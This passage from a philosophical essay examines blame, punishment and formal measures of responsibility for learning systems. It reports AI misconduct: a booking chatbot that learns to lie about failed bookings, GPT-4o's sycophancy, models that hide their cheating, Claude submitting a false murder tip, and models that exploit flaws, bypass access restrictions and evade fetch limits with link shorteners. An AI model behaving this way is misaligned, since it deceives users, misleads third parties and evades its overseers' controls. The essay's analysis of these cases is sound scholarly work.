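| Signalling norms | Someone objects to a racist joke, and the victim learns that she has an ally | Survives |
| Managing relationships | An employer stops trusting a butler who neglects the staff plan | Survives |

Altehenger and Menges don't regret losing retribution, because they see nothing good in making wrongdoers suffer for its own sake. They think a system might even respond to blame better than people do, because it wouldn't relapse through weakness of will and, if its developers programmed it well, wouldn't blame somebody else. The tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggest that programming a system this well takes some work, since models that had cheated didn't reliably admit it.

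A system that learns from blame also learns from mistaken blame. Users gave Williams and colleagues' chatbot low ratings when it reported failed bookings. They were in effect blaming it for honesty, and it learned to lie. A person in that job could have decided the customers were being unfair.

Altehenger and Menges compare machines with the dead when they discuss blame as conversation. People still discuss the crimes of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who can't explain themselves or ask for forgiveness, because the discussion helps the living see what was wrong. For the same reason, people could discuss a self-driving car that puts speed before pedestrians' safety. Blame as protest or signalling doesn't need a target that listens either, because the real audience is often bystanders and victims.

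All this is true, but it gives us little reason to blame the system itself if protest and signalling work equally well without doing so. Campaigners have protested against landmines for decades, showing victims that other people are on their side. They do this without blaming the mines, by condemning what mines do and blaming the governments and manufacturers behind them.

Relationship management has a similar weakness, because people also stop relying on ordinary tools, such as a ladder with a cracked rung. Altehenger and Menges imagine a program that takes over the butler's job and starts neglecting the staff plan to search for bargains online. Its users stop relying on it and order another. Altehenger and Menges compare this to taking away a ferry company's licence after a fatal accident, which the philosopher Tim Scanlon counts as a kind of blame. If the program has minimal agency, it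 has priorities and the ladder doesn't, but users would respond to both in the same way.

### Punishing something that can't suffer

Punishment normally harms its target more than criticism does. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), a paper on autonomous weapons, is the usual source for the claim that a machine can't be harmed in this way. Sparrow argues that we can hold an agent responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to make its target suffer. He concludes that we can't punish a machine or hold it responsible, because it can't suffer.

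Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, points out that we punish companies with fines, though companies don't seem able to respond in the way Sparrow requires. Sparrow could answer that a fine at least hurts the owners. Fining a robot taxi would hurt its owner too, which suggests that we would be punishing the owner rather than the taxi.

The claim also depends on what counts as suffering. Altehenger and Menges list painful experiences and frustrated desires among the possible forms of harm. If Tesber, the ruthless automated taxi, wants profit, taking its fares would frustrate that desire without causing it pain, but the family of the man it killed would probably not feel that justice had been done.

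Their dissatisfaction is the subject of what John Danaher called the "retribution gap" in 2016. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* sets out his argument in steps, which come to this:

1. Learning systems can't be morally responsible for what they do.
2. Sometimes nobody can justly hold any person responsible either.
3. When an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them.
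4. So people will sometimes look for someone to punish when there is no suitable target.

The first two steps give Matthias's responsibility gap, and the third adds a claim about psychology. Danaher fears that people will punish a scapegoat or lose trust in the law. The second step limits how often this can happen, because somebody has usually been careless. In Myanmar, for instance, there were many people to punish for the violence.

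Gogoshin discusses two replies to Danaher's worry about what people will do with their desire for retribution. Kraaijeveld argues that this desire rests on unreliable intuitions. That may be so, but people can still have the desire. Königs answers the worry more directly by suggesting that sanctions meant to prevent future harm could also satisfy the public. A large fine, for example, might both make a company more careful and satisfy the public.

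Punishing the machine probably wouldn't help. Gogoshin describes a "blame vacuum", in which people direct blame at something that can't feel guilt and that they can't forgive. Gogoshin also notes that the same problem arises with human wrongdoers, many of whom never show remorse, and that victims then have to find another way to make peace with what happened.

Tigard thinks we can still hold machines responsible in more limited ways. Gogoshin explains that Tigard builds on Shoemaker's view, so a system could be responsible in one sense and not in others. Sanctions could also work as feedback for a system that learns, though Tigard thinks they are less likely to work on a system that is more intelligent than we are. He admits that this falls short of the responsibility we ascribe to people.

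Tollon illustrates another of Tigard's proposals, "technological answerability", with Netflix. If you asked Netflix why it recommended a show, its answer might cite your viewing history or a sponsorship deal. That would be useful, but it would not provide the justification that Smith's kind of answerability requires.

### What retraining holds to account

Imagine that an airline's chatbot tells a customer it has booked her flight, although the booking tool has failed. She misses her sister's wedding. The airline retrains the chatbot with a penalty for such lies, and the lies stop. It isn't obvious that anyone has held the chatbot to account.

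Suppose the airline had found the habit in testing and run the same retraining before any customer used the chatbot. The calculations and the resulting model would have been the same, but nobody would call the retraining punishment, because there was no offence to punish. The customer and the wedding play no part in the retraining, whereas accountability concerns what someone did and to whom. Schlick could accept the comparison, since he thought punishment was only about the future, but most people will see it as a reason to reject his theory.

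Copying also makes it hard to treat retraining as punishment. If the airline runs 1,000 copies of the chatbot, only one of them lied to this customer, but all of them have the same stored numbers. If retraining is punishment, retraining the model and replacing every copy would punish 999 copies for something they didn't do. Retraining only the copy that lied would leave 999 others that could tell the next customer the same lie. Neither problem arises if the airline is only correcting a shared habit. That habit may well be attributable to the model, but correcting it doesn't hold any copy responsible for the lie.

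The customer could complain to the chatbot, and it might apologise well. But if its stored numbers stay fixed and it keeps no record of the conversation, neither the apology nor any promise that came with it will affect the copy that the next customer talks to.

Deletion looks more like a punishment because it is so drastic, but developers also retire models simply because they are outdated. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, people understood this as a product recall. A company that keeps a backup can also undo a deletion by loading a file. Deletion protects users, but it could deter other models only if they learned about it and changed their behavior as a result.

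Retraining isn't ruled out as punishment just because it improves a system, since prison can also reform people. But a prisoner can connect the sentence with the crime, dispute or accept it, and apologise to the victim. If surgeons removed a thief's desire to steal while he slept, he would be less dangerous, but he would not have answered for the thefts. Retraining resembles the surgery more than the prison sentence. It would come closer to accountability if the system remembered the complaint, understood it, changed its conduct for that reason and helped to repair the damage. Gogoshin thinks robots might one day do more of the repair work than people can, since some of it is dangerous.

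For now, the airline can answer to the customer by admitting the fault, explaining it and paying her. Retraining the chatbot would then be part of putting things right. If the airline retrains the chatbot but tells her nothing, nobody has answered to her.

### The risk of a scapegoat

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) notes that AI systems may become convenient targets for blame because they lose nothing by being blamed, and cites evidence that people tend to blame them when it serves their own interests. The study also links blame to how much of a mind people see in the system. A company that gives its chatbot a name and a cheerful personality may therefore be making it a better scapegoat, intentionally or not. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022) adds that people may escape some punishment by letting an artificial agent act for them.

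Altehenger and Menges take seriously the risk that blaming a system will let the people at fault escape blame, and they accept that this risk may sometimes outweigh the reason to blame the system. But in other cases no person is at fault, so blaming the system doesn't help anyone escape blame. And sometimes the people at fault aren't there when someone needs to object. For example, if a robot waiter served white customers before everyone else, another diner might want to support the victims by objecting at once.

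The second reply assumes we know that nobody is at fault. Usually we learn that only by investigating, and blaming the machine at the outset gives people a reason not to investigate. The waiter is a better example, because silence would further insult the customers who were kept waiting. But the diner can say loudly that this is wrong and refuse to be served first without deciding whether the robot, the restaurant or the manufacturer is to blame.

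Gogoshin would prefer less blame overall, and cites an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller. According to Waller, Toyota used to punish assembly-line workers for mistakes, so the workers hid their mistakes and cars left the factory with several defects. After Toyota began to treat reports of mistakes as useful and look for deeper causes, quality improved greatly. Air traffic controllers also made far fewer errors after a similar change. An engineer who expects to lose her job over a bad metric has the same reason as those workers to keep quiet, or to blame the algorithm.

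This is good advice for a company that wants to find its mistakes. Toyota didn't want defective cars, but Facebook earned money from engagement and had years of warnings about Myanmar. When a harmful pattern is profitable, more reports may change little unless the people who choose the metric also have something to lose.

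## What a partial share of responsibility could mean

Harari thinks the algorithms' share of the blame for Myanmar would matter even if it were only 1 percent. "Partly responsible" has at least three meanings, and evidence for one may not support the others. This is true even of a small share, which sounds easy to accept because it leaves almost all the blame with people.

### A barn fire

Suppose a barn burns down. If two adults set fire to it together, each is partly responsible in the sense that the other is responsible too, although both knew exactly what they were doing. If a nine-year-old started the fire alone while playing with matches, she shares the responsibility with nobody, but she is less responsible than an adult would be because she understands less about fire. If a farmhand started it by switching on a heater with a hidden fault, he is responsible only in the sense that he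 caused it, and nobody can fairly blame him.

Harari seems to mean that several parties share responsibility, since he lists the algorithms alongside the army's leaders, the monk Wirathu and Facebook's executives. A figure as low as 1 percent suggests a reduced degree of responsibility, like the child's. The limited evidence from Myanmar supports only causal responsibility, like the farmhand's.

### Responsibility is not a pie

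Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that other people's guilt doesn't reduce yours. How responsible you are depends on you, the outcome and the connection between them, such as what you did, what you knew and how much control you had. People often talk instead as if every harm came with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that assigning more to the executives leaves less for the algorithm, a mistake some philosophers call the pie fallacy.

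Suppose a man throws a lit match into a barn, and the match is enough to burn it down. At the same moment, a stranger he doesn't know is there throws in another match from the far side. The man has done exactly what he would have done without the stranger, with the same knowledge and the same result. It would be absurd if the stranger's act cut his responsibility in half.

Other people's actions can still matter indirectly, by affecting how much a person contributed. If two men push a car off a cliff and neither could have moved it alone, each may have contributed less than a man who pushed it off by himself, though philosophers disagree about this. But either man's contribution would be just as small if a landslide had supplied the rest of the force. His responsibility depends on how much he did, regardless of whether another guilty person did the rest.

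For the same reason, a manager who chose a harmful metric would be no less responsible if the ranker were shown to be an agent, and blaming the manager would not clear the ranker of responsibility.

Compensation, however, is a fixed total that can be divided. If a victim lost $100 and one person pays $70, only $30 remains for anyone else to pay. That is one reason courts use percentages of fault that add up to 100. But a court may divide the bill for many reasons, including who can afford to pay, so we can't infer moral responsibility from each person's share.

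### Counting the changes

Computer scientists have tried to measure responsibility without assuming a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(k + 1)

A cause's share of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that cause made the difference. Anything that isn't a cause of the outcome scores 0. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning voters scores 1, because any of them could have reversed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the election, so each voter scores 1/6.

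Suppose a riot has three causes. A manager chooses engagement as the metric for a feed and also pays publishers by engagement (M), so they write inflammatory rumours. A developer releases the feed without a filter that would have removed the rumours (D). The feed learns to put rumours at the top of everyone's screen (S). If any one of these had been missing, there would have been no riot. No other change is needed before each makes the difference, so k is 0 and each scores 1. The scores add up to 3, which is no problem if responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among the causes.

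Someone who wants shares that add up to 1 can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The factors are added one at a time, in every possible order, and each factor's share is the fraction of orders in which adding it completes the conditions for the harm. Here the last factor added always completes them, and each factor comes last in a third of the orders, so M, D and S get 1/3 each.

In a second version of the riot, human agitators (H) also spread the rumours by hand, and they reach enough people to start a riot without the ranking. The riot now requires M, D and either S or H. M and D still score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. S scores 1/2 because one other change, stopping the agitators, is needed before the riot depends on S. H scores 1/2 for the same reason.

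The Shapley shares are much less equal. Four factors can arrive in 24 orders. S completes the conditions only if M and D have both arrived and H hasn't, which happens in two orders: M, D, S, H and D, M, S, H. S therefore gets 2/24, or 1/12, and H gets the same. M and D split the remaining 20 orders equally and get 5/12 each.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) instead uses a yes-or-no test, which counts an agent as responsible for a harm if it had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the other agents did. In the second riot, the manager and the developer count as responsible by this test. The policy and the agitators do not, because either was enough to cause the riot without the other.

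| Factor in the second riot | Chockler and Halpern's score | Shapley share | Could it alone have guaranteed prevention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric (M) | 1 | 5/12 | Yes |
| Unguarded release (D) | 1 | 5/12 | Yes |
| Learned policy (S) | 1/2 | 1/12 | No |
| Agitators (H) | 1/2 | 1/12 | No |

The methods disagree because they measure different things. Chockler and Halpern count the fewest changes needed to make a factor decisive, and S needs only one. The Shapley value averages over all the orders of the factors, and S is decisive in very few of them. Jiang and Naumov test for the power to prevent the harm.

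None of this measures fault. The agitators are the only people in the story who wanted a riot, yet they get the lowest figures in the table. Jiang and Naumov give a real example in which an uncle of one of them braked at a yellow light, and a lorry ran into his car from behind and broke his neck. By their test, the uncle was responsible for the collision because he could have driven on, while the lorry driver was not because he couldn't have avoided it. They credit the principle behind the test to Frankfurt, although he attacked it with the story of Jones and Black.

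Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. The measure conflicts with the verdict on the man with the match, because he scores 1 if he acts alone but 1/2 if the stranger throws a match too. That is a reasonable measure of how much depended on him, but as a measure of his moral responsibility it looks like the pie fallacy again.

### Whether the learned policy is a separate party

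The feed learned its policy because it had to raise the metric, it was released without a filter, and viewers engaged with the rumours. Yet the descriptions of both riots list the policy beside the metric and the release, as though it had arisen independently, as the agitators did.

If we treat the policy as a result of M and D, the first riot has two parties, and each one's Shapley share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. So listing the software as a party takes a third of the total away from the people, though the riot is the same. The shares also depend on how finely we divide the people. If three teams did the developer's work, and the riot needed a mistake from each, there are five parties and the software's share falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

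Removing the policy from the second riot has the even odder effect of lowering the agitators' Shapley share from 1/12 to 0, because once M and D are in place, the policy follows and the riot happens with or without the agitators. Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids this because it lets us imagine the policy switched off while everything else stays as it was. The agitators and the policy both keep their scores of 1/2.

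Something can depend on someone else's choices and still be a separate party. An employee who carries out a manager's order would not have acted without it, but we still treat the two as separate parties. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré in which one man drops a lit cigarette in the bracken near a forest. Just as the fire is about to go out, another man deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré treat only the second man as the cause. Chockler and Halpern would count both men as causes if the second would never have started a fire without seeing the first one.

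If a breeze had revived the fire instead, it would also have made a difference, but nobody would consider blaming it. The simple feed is like the breeze. It is a cause, and an investigator who wants to prevent the next riot should list it as one, but it adds no purpose or judgement of its own to what the manager and the developer did. A language model that understood what an instruction would lead to, and could refuse to follow it, would be more like the employee.

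The formulas can't settle this, because whoever lists the parties has to decide it before calculating anything. Jiang and Naumov's test has the same limitation. In the first riot, the policy passes the test if we count it as an agent that could have shown other posts. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

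Timing also matters, because the manager and the developer act before the policy exists. In *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov describe two factories on a river, each with 20 kilograms of a pollutant. Fifteen kilograms will kill the fish. Factory A dumps its load, then factory B does the same. By their test neither is responsible, because A could not have guaranteed that B would hold back, and B acted too late to save the fish. But if A had held back, B would have been responsible for any dead fish. Jiang and Naumov therefore hold A responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which they call second-order responsibility. They prove that if each of n agents acts once, in a fixed sequence, someone is always responsible at some order up to n.

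In their example, a conference chair doesn't assign a reviewer to a paper, so no reviewer is at fault when nobody reads it. A manager who launches a feed without assigning anyone to monitor its effects is in much the same position.

### Measures that depend on beliefs

The scores so far don't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure for that, which they call blame. To calculate it, they multiply the agent's degree of responsibility in each situation it thought possible before acting by the probability it gave that situation, then add up the results.

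"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" illustrates the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has a degree of responsibility of 1, but his degree of blame may be 0 if he had no idea that this could happen.

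The manager in the first riot might have thought her choice of metric had a 10% chance of leading to a riot. Her degree of blame is then 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. If she had read the warnings on her desk, she might have put the chance at 60%, and her degree of blame would be 0.6. Chockler and Halpern allow blame to be calculated from the beliefs a person should have had. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, and that the calculation should assume he did.

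Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, adds the cost of doing something else. The formula compares what the agent did with one alternative:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost)/N

δ is how much likelier the harm was, by the agent's own estimate, with the chosen action than with the alternative. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent, or 0 if it would have cost less. N must be larger than any of the costs, and it sets how far cost can excuse. The larger N is, the less cost matters. After doing this for every alternative, take the highest result. The cost term is there for people like Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. We don't usually blame Bob for letting Tom die.

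Suppose the manager thinks a riot has a 30% chance if the feed ranks posts by engagement, 10% if it orders them by date, and 15% if it ranks them by what users say they want. Compared with engagement ranking, ordering by date would cost her firm 4 units and the survey ranking 1 unit. If N is 10, her blameworthiness is 0.20 × 6/10, or 0.12, relative to ordering by date, and 0.15 × 9/10, or 0.135, relative to the survey ranking. The higher figure counts, so she is most open to criticism for not using the cheaper survey ranking, although ordering by date would have been safer. If N is 100, the figures are about 0.19 and 0.15, so she is most open to criticism for not ordering by date. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

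These figures needn't add up to 1 either. In another of their examples, a fishery collapses because everyone overfishes. Each fisherman could correctly have believed that the others would overfish whatever he did, so each has a very low degree of blameworthiness. The group could have saved the fishery, so its degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members. The engineers at a large company may be in the same position if each reasonably expects the feed to launch even without their help.

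If we treat the simple feed's estimates of engagement as beliefs, the formula gives it a score of 0.02 for getting a viewer to engage, which is 0.06 for an outraged post minus 0.04 for a calm one. We can't do the same calculation for the riot, because the feed has no state that represents riots. This differs from the case of the child with the gun, who may have thought an accident impossible. We could treat the missing state as a probability of zero, which would make the feed's blame zero, but strictly speaking both measures are undefined for the feed.

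Using the beliefs that the feed should have had doesn't help. The doctor should have known about the drug because he could have read its leaflet, but the feed could not have read anything. The formula works with any probabilities we enter, so a well-informed person's probabilities would give a high score to the feed, but also to a river that floods a village.

A language model comes closer to qualifying for partial responsibility. Some models behave as if they know that people would object to what they are doing. If researchers could measure the probability that such a model assigned to a harm, they could put that number into either formula. They would still have to show that the model had alternatives and preferences in the relevant sense, and the resulting score would not settle whether blaming the model was fair.

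### What the 1 percent could measure

Blame has no fixed total, so Harari's figure of 1 percent makes no sense if he means a share of such a total. He could mean 1 percent of a compensation bill, but an algorithm has no money, so someone else would have to pay its part.

A score of 1 percent on Chockler and Halpern's measure is 1/(99 + 1). A voter gets that score when a candidate wins by 199 votes to 0, since 99 others would have to switch sides before that one vote mattered. With that score, the ranking would have been one of many causes, and removing it alone would not have prevented the violence. Such a low score fits badly with Harari's description of the algorithms as kingmakers. If the algorithms' choice had settled who prevailed, and the violence had depended on that, they would score 1.

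A Shapley share of 1 percent could mean that the ranking was one of 100 factors and that the violence needed all of them. But if we group the other 99 into two factors, "Facebook's staff" and "the army", the ranking's share rises to a third. The share depends so much on how we group the factors that we can't learn much about the algorithm from it.

The figure makes the most sense as an estimate of how much difference the ranking made. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbours' risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Glenn, a neighbour, catches one. Of every 30 colds among people like Glenn, 10 are due to the spray, so the chance that Joe caused this one is 1/3. If a cold costs $300, that suggests Joe should pay $100. Similarly, "1 percent" could mean that out of every 1,000 people killed in Myanmar, 10 would have lived if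 Facebook had shown posts in order of date.

Someone could in principle measure that, but nobody has, and the true figure might be zero or much higher than 1 percent. Even ten deaths in every thousand would be terrible and a good reason to change the ranking, but it would establish only causal responsibility. Yanagizawa's figures for Rwanda imply that the extremist radio station accounted for roughly 40 percent of the killings in the villages that could receive it, yet nobody concludes that the transmitter was 40 percent to blame.

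Harari may mean that the algorithm is 1 percent as responsible as an adult who knowingly did the same thing. We hold older children responsible to some degree because they have some grasp of why they shouldn't hurt people. An algorithm would need at least a little of that understanding to be responsible at all. The simple feed has none, and there is no evidence that Facebook's ranker had any, so the right figure for both is zero. The figure might be above zero for some language models, but nobody can measure it precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 5.

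If the algorithm is responsible in only one sense, a percentage can't describe its responsibility. For example, it might be fully a cause of the violence but not accountable for it at all, and there is no sensible way to average causation and accountability.

Harari's claim that Myanmar was historically new requires only that the lowest possible share of responsibility for Facebook's ranker be above zero. If the share measures causal influence, it probably was above zero, but so was the influence of radio transmitters and printing presses in earlier atrocities. If it measures blame, a share above zero would be new. But blame depends on what an agent believed about the harm, and as far as anyone knows, the ranker had no beliefs about it.

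## How responsibility falls on developers, managers and users

The people who built and ran Facebook's ranker and chose its metric did have beliefs about the violence in Myanmar, and those beliefs changed as warnings arrived. How responsible a person is for what a learning system does depends largely on which decisions they made and what they could have known at the time.

Suppose a software firm trains a chatbot to book flights, and an airline licenses it for its website. The firm's manager chooses customer ratings as the metric, and the chatbot learns to claim that failed bookings went through, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did. Some customers arrive at the airport and find they have no seat. The airline is the user here because it used the chatbot to serve its passengers.

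### Six decisions about one chatbot

| Decision | Who controls it | What they can know | What they are responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the metric | The firm's manager | That customers may reward good news whether or not it is true | Answerable for the choice; accountable if a safer metric was easy to find |
| Building and training | Developers, within the manager's budget and schedule | How the reward is computed and what it leaves out | Answerable for the design; accountable for omitting an obvious precaution |
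| Testing | Developers and testers | What the chatbot does in the situations they try | Accountable for not trying an obvious situation |
| Releasing | The manager | The test results, the testers' doubts and what nobody tested | Accountable for taking an unreasonable risk |
| Watching | The firm, and the airline for its own passengers | Complaints and records of conversations | Accountable for not looking |
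| Continuing after a warning | The manager, though the airline can also switch the chatbot off | That the harm is probably happening | Accountable for harm they knowingly allow, which is also attributable to them because it shows what they care about |

Everyone in the table helped cause the passengers' trouble, and some may have to pay compensation even if they weren't at fault. It is harder to say who deserves blame.

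Developers decide how to turn the manager's chosen metric into a reward, which weakens the excuse that they only optimised that metric. They could have counted a high rating only when the airline's records contained the booking, and the lie would then have earned no reward. If they thought of that check and dropped it to meet a deadline, they share the blame with the manager who set the deadline.

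Testers can miss a habit like this without being lazy. If the booking tool fails in one conversation in 200 and they read 100 conversations, there is a 61% chance that they see no failures and so miss the lie. But they could switch the tool off and watch what the chatbot says. Williams and colleagues described this lie in 2024, so a tester in 2026 has little excuse for not trying this.

The airline can't retrain the chatbot, but it writes some of the chatbot's instructions. If it adds "never end a conversation on bad news", it has helped set the chatbot's goal. As Vaid's experiments showed, even an ordinary sentence in the instructions can encourage cheating. The airline's check-in staff will also meet the stranded passengers before anyone at the software firm hears of them, so the airline has a duty to pass their complaints on to the firm.

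### Getting a lie without asking for one

A manager who sets a goal can benefit from dishonesty without asking for it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how people use that opportunity. Participants saw die rolls and earned more money when higher numbers were reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.

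Other participants had a machine do the reporting, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

- When they wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report after a 2, about 75% were honest.
- When they chose example data for the machine to learn from, about half were honest.
- When they only set a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12–16% were honest.

The pattern was similar whether people had to use the machine or could choose to. Turning a dial towards profit produces the same lie as writing "if the die shows 2, report 6", but it feels much less like an instruction to lie.

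These participants could easily work out what the machine would do, because lying was the only way to earn more from a die roll. A manager who chooses engagement or customer ratings as a metric may not foresee the result. The stakes in the experiments were also small. The experiments therefore don't show that managers choose harmful metrics on purpose, but they do weaken the defence that nobody ordered the harm, because people who want to profit from a lie often prefer an arrangement in which they don't have to order it.

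### When the manager finds out

A manager's fault can grow a great deal while the system stays the same. Suppose the manager of the booking chatbot initially sees a 10% chance that it lies about failed bookings. If it does, a passenger complains of a nonexistent booking in 50% of weeks. If it doesn't, confused passengers still produce such a complaint in 5% of weeks. After one week with a complaint, she should put the chance that the chatbot lies at about 53%, and after a second such week at about 92%.

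Before the first complaint, she could say that she had tested the chatbot sensibly and taken a reasonable risk. After the first, she ought to have someone check. After the second, she needs a good reason to leave the chatbot running unchanged. There probably isn't one, since the firm could make it show a booking reference from the airline's own system, or stop it from taking bookings until the firm fixes it.

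If she keeps the metric because the ratings look good, she is now knowingly profiting from the chatbot's lie. Her position is then close to that of someone who typed the lie into the program, and it hardly matters that the chatbot learned it by trial and error. Facebook's managers moved some way toward this position as the warnings about Myanmar accumulated.

A large company receives thousands of complaints, many of them mistaken, and can't withdraw a product over each one. An engineer who finds the lie may have no power to stop it. She has done much of her duty once she reports it to someone who can, and that person then has less excuse for not acting.

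Some managers may prefer not to find out. If the manager tells her staff not to search the records for false bookings, her suspicion may never rise above 10%. Like the sea captain who was too drunk to steer, she caused the condition that she now offers as an excuse.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes most of these decisions in a real case, the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. It is the main source, so the account comes from the party at fault. Sycophancy here means pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their own good. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

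OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and gives each a weight. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 7 points and a flattering one 6, so training favours candour. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the candid answers and 80% of the flattering ones. If each thumbs-up adds 10 points, candid answers average 13 points and flattering ones 14, so training now favours flattery even though the main signal hasn't changed.

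Most test results were good. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would likely do well in such a trial. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for its models discouraged it, but none of the tests required before release measured it.

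Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on good metrics over this vague unease and released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025.

OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it described the release as "the wrong call" and wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly, and promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when the metrics looked good.

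The users who clicked the thumbs-up button helped cause the flattery, but OpenAI didn't blame them or the model. It was right not to blame the users, because they were saying whether they liked an answer and had no way of knowing how much weight OpenAI would put on their clicks or what the model would learn from them.

OpenAI deserves some blame for releasing the update, since flattery was a foreseeable harm when it added that signal. The testers' doubts were vague, though, and a company that held back every update because a few testers disliked its tone would release very little. The lack of a test for flattery is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew of the risk and could have checked for it. OpenAI would have been much more at fault if it had left the update running after that Sunday because users liked it.

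The statement is a fairly good example of answerability, with an explanation, an admission of error and a list of changes. But because it uses "we" throughout, outsiders can't tell who chose the weight of the new signal or who overruled the testers, so they can judge only the company as a whole.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

OpenAI noticed its mistake within days, while in 2026 Anthropic took more than two months to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip about a murder.

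On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects tips for the Philadelphia police, and Claude filled in the form for a real case. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude wrote "I may have information regarding this case", said it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

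The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic made public that autumn. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its models' behaviour into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
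- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching webpages

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip looks different, because Claude was instructed to carry out tasks on webpages, and submitting a form is an obvious task for a page that has one. Nobody has shown that Claude learned to send false tips because they raised some metric. But the case is still useful for judging the people involved, because Anthropic was the developer, manager and user, and had nobody else to blame.

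Its staff chose pages at random, so they could not have predicted this particular page, but they could have predicted the kind of problem. A program that performs invented tasks on enough real websites will eventually reach a form where false information matters. Blocking the final "submit" step or running the test on copies of websites would have prevented the problem.

The police were angry about the delay as well as the tip. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the time Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

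That complaint covers two different faults. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 days, and its fault in that period was sending a model out to public websites without promptly checking what it did there. It knew for the last nine days, which may be a reasonable time to establish the facts, but the police had an invented witness statement in their records and a strong claim to be told early.

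Better monitoring would have to look for the right behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This precaution is sensible, but it could easily miss a model that had permission to visit a website and filled in the wrong form there.

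The harm was small partly because of the spam filter, which was the website's precaution, not Anthropic's. If the tip had got through, a detective might have wasted days on it. Anthropic would then have caused more harm without having been any more careless.

*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials later met Anthropic's representatives. Anthropic also notified the other agencies involved, briefed the White House, restricted some of its models' internet access during testing and said that it was changing its training. The police said that an AI system had presented made-up information as a witness's, but they told the company to strengthen its safeguards. They treated Claude as the source of the problem but held Anthropic responsible for it.

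### Many hands

A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI is made up of many people, so it can be hard to say which of them is responsible for a harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" among public officials in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists it with three other barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified: dismissing harm as the result of a bug, using the computer as a scapegoat, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

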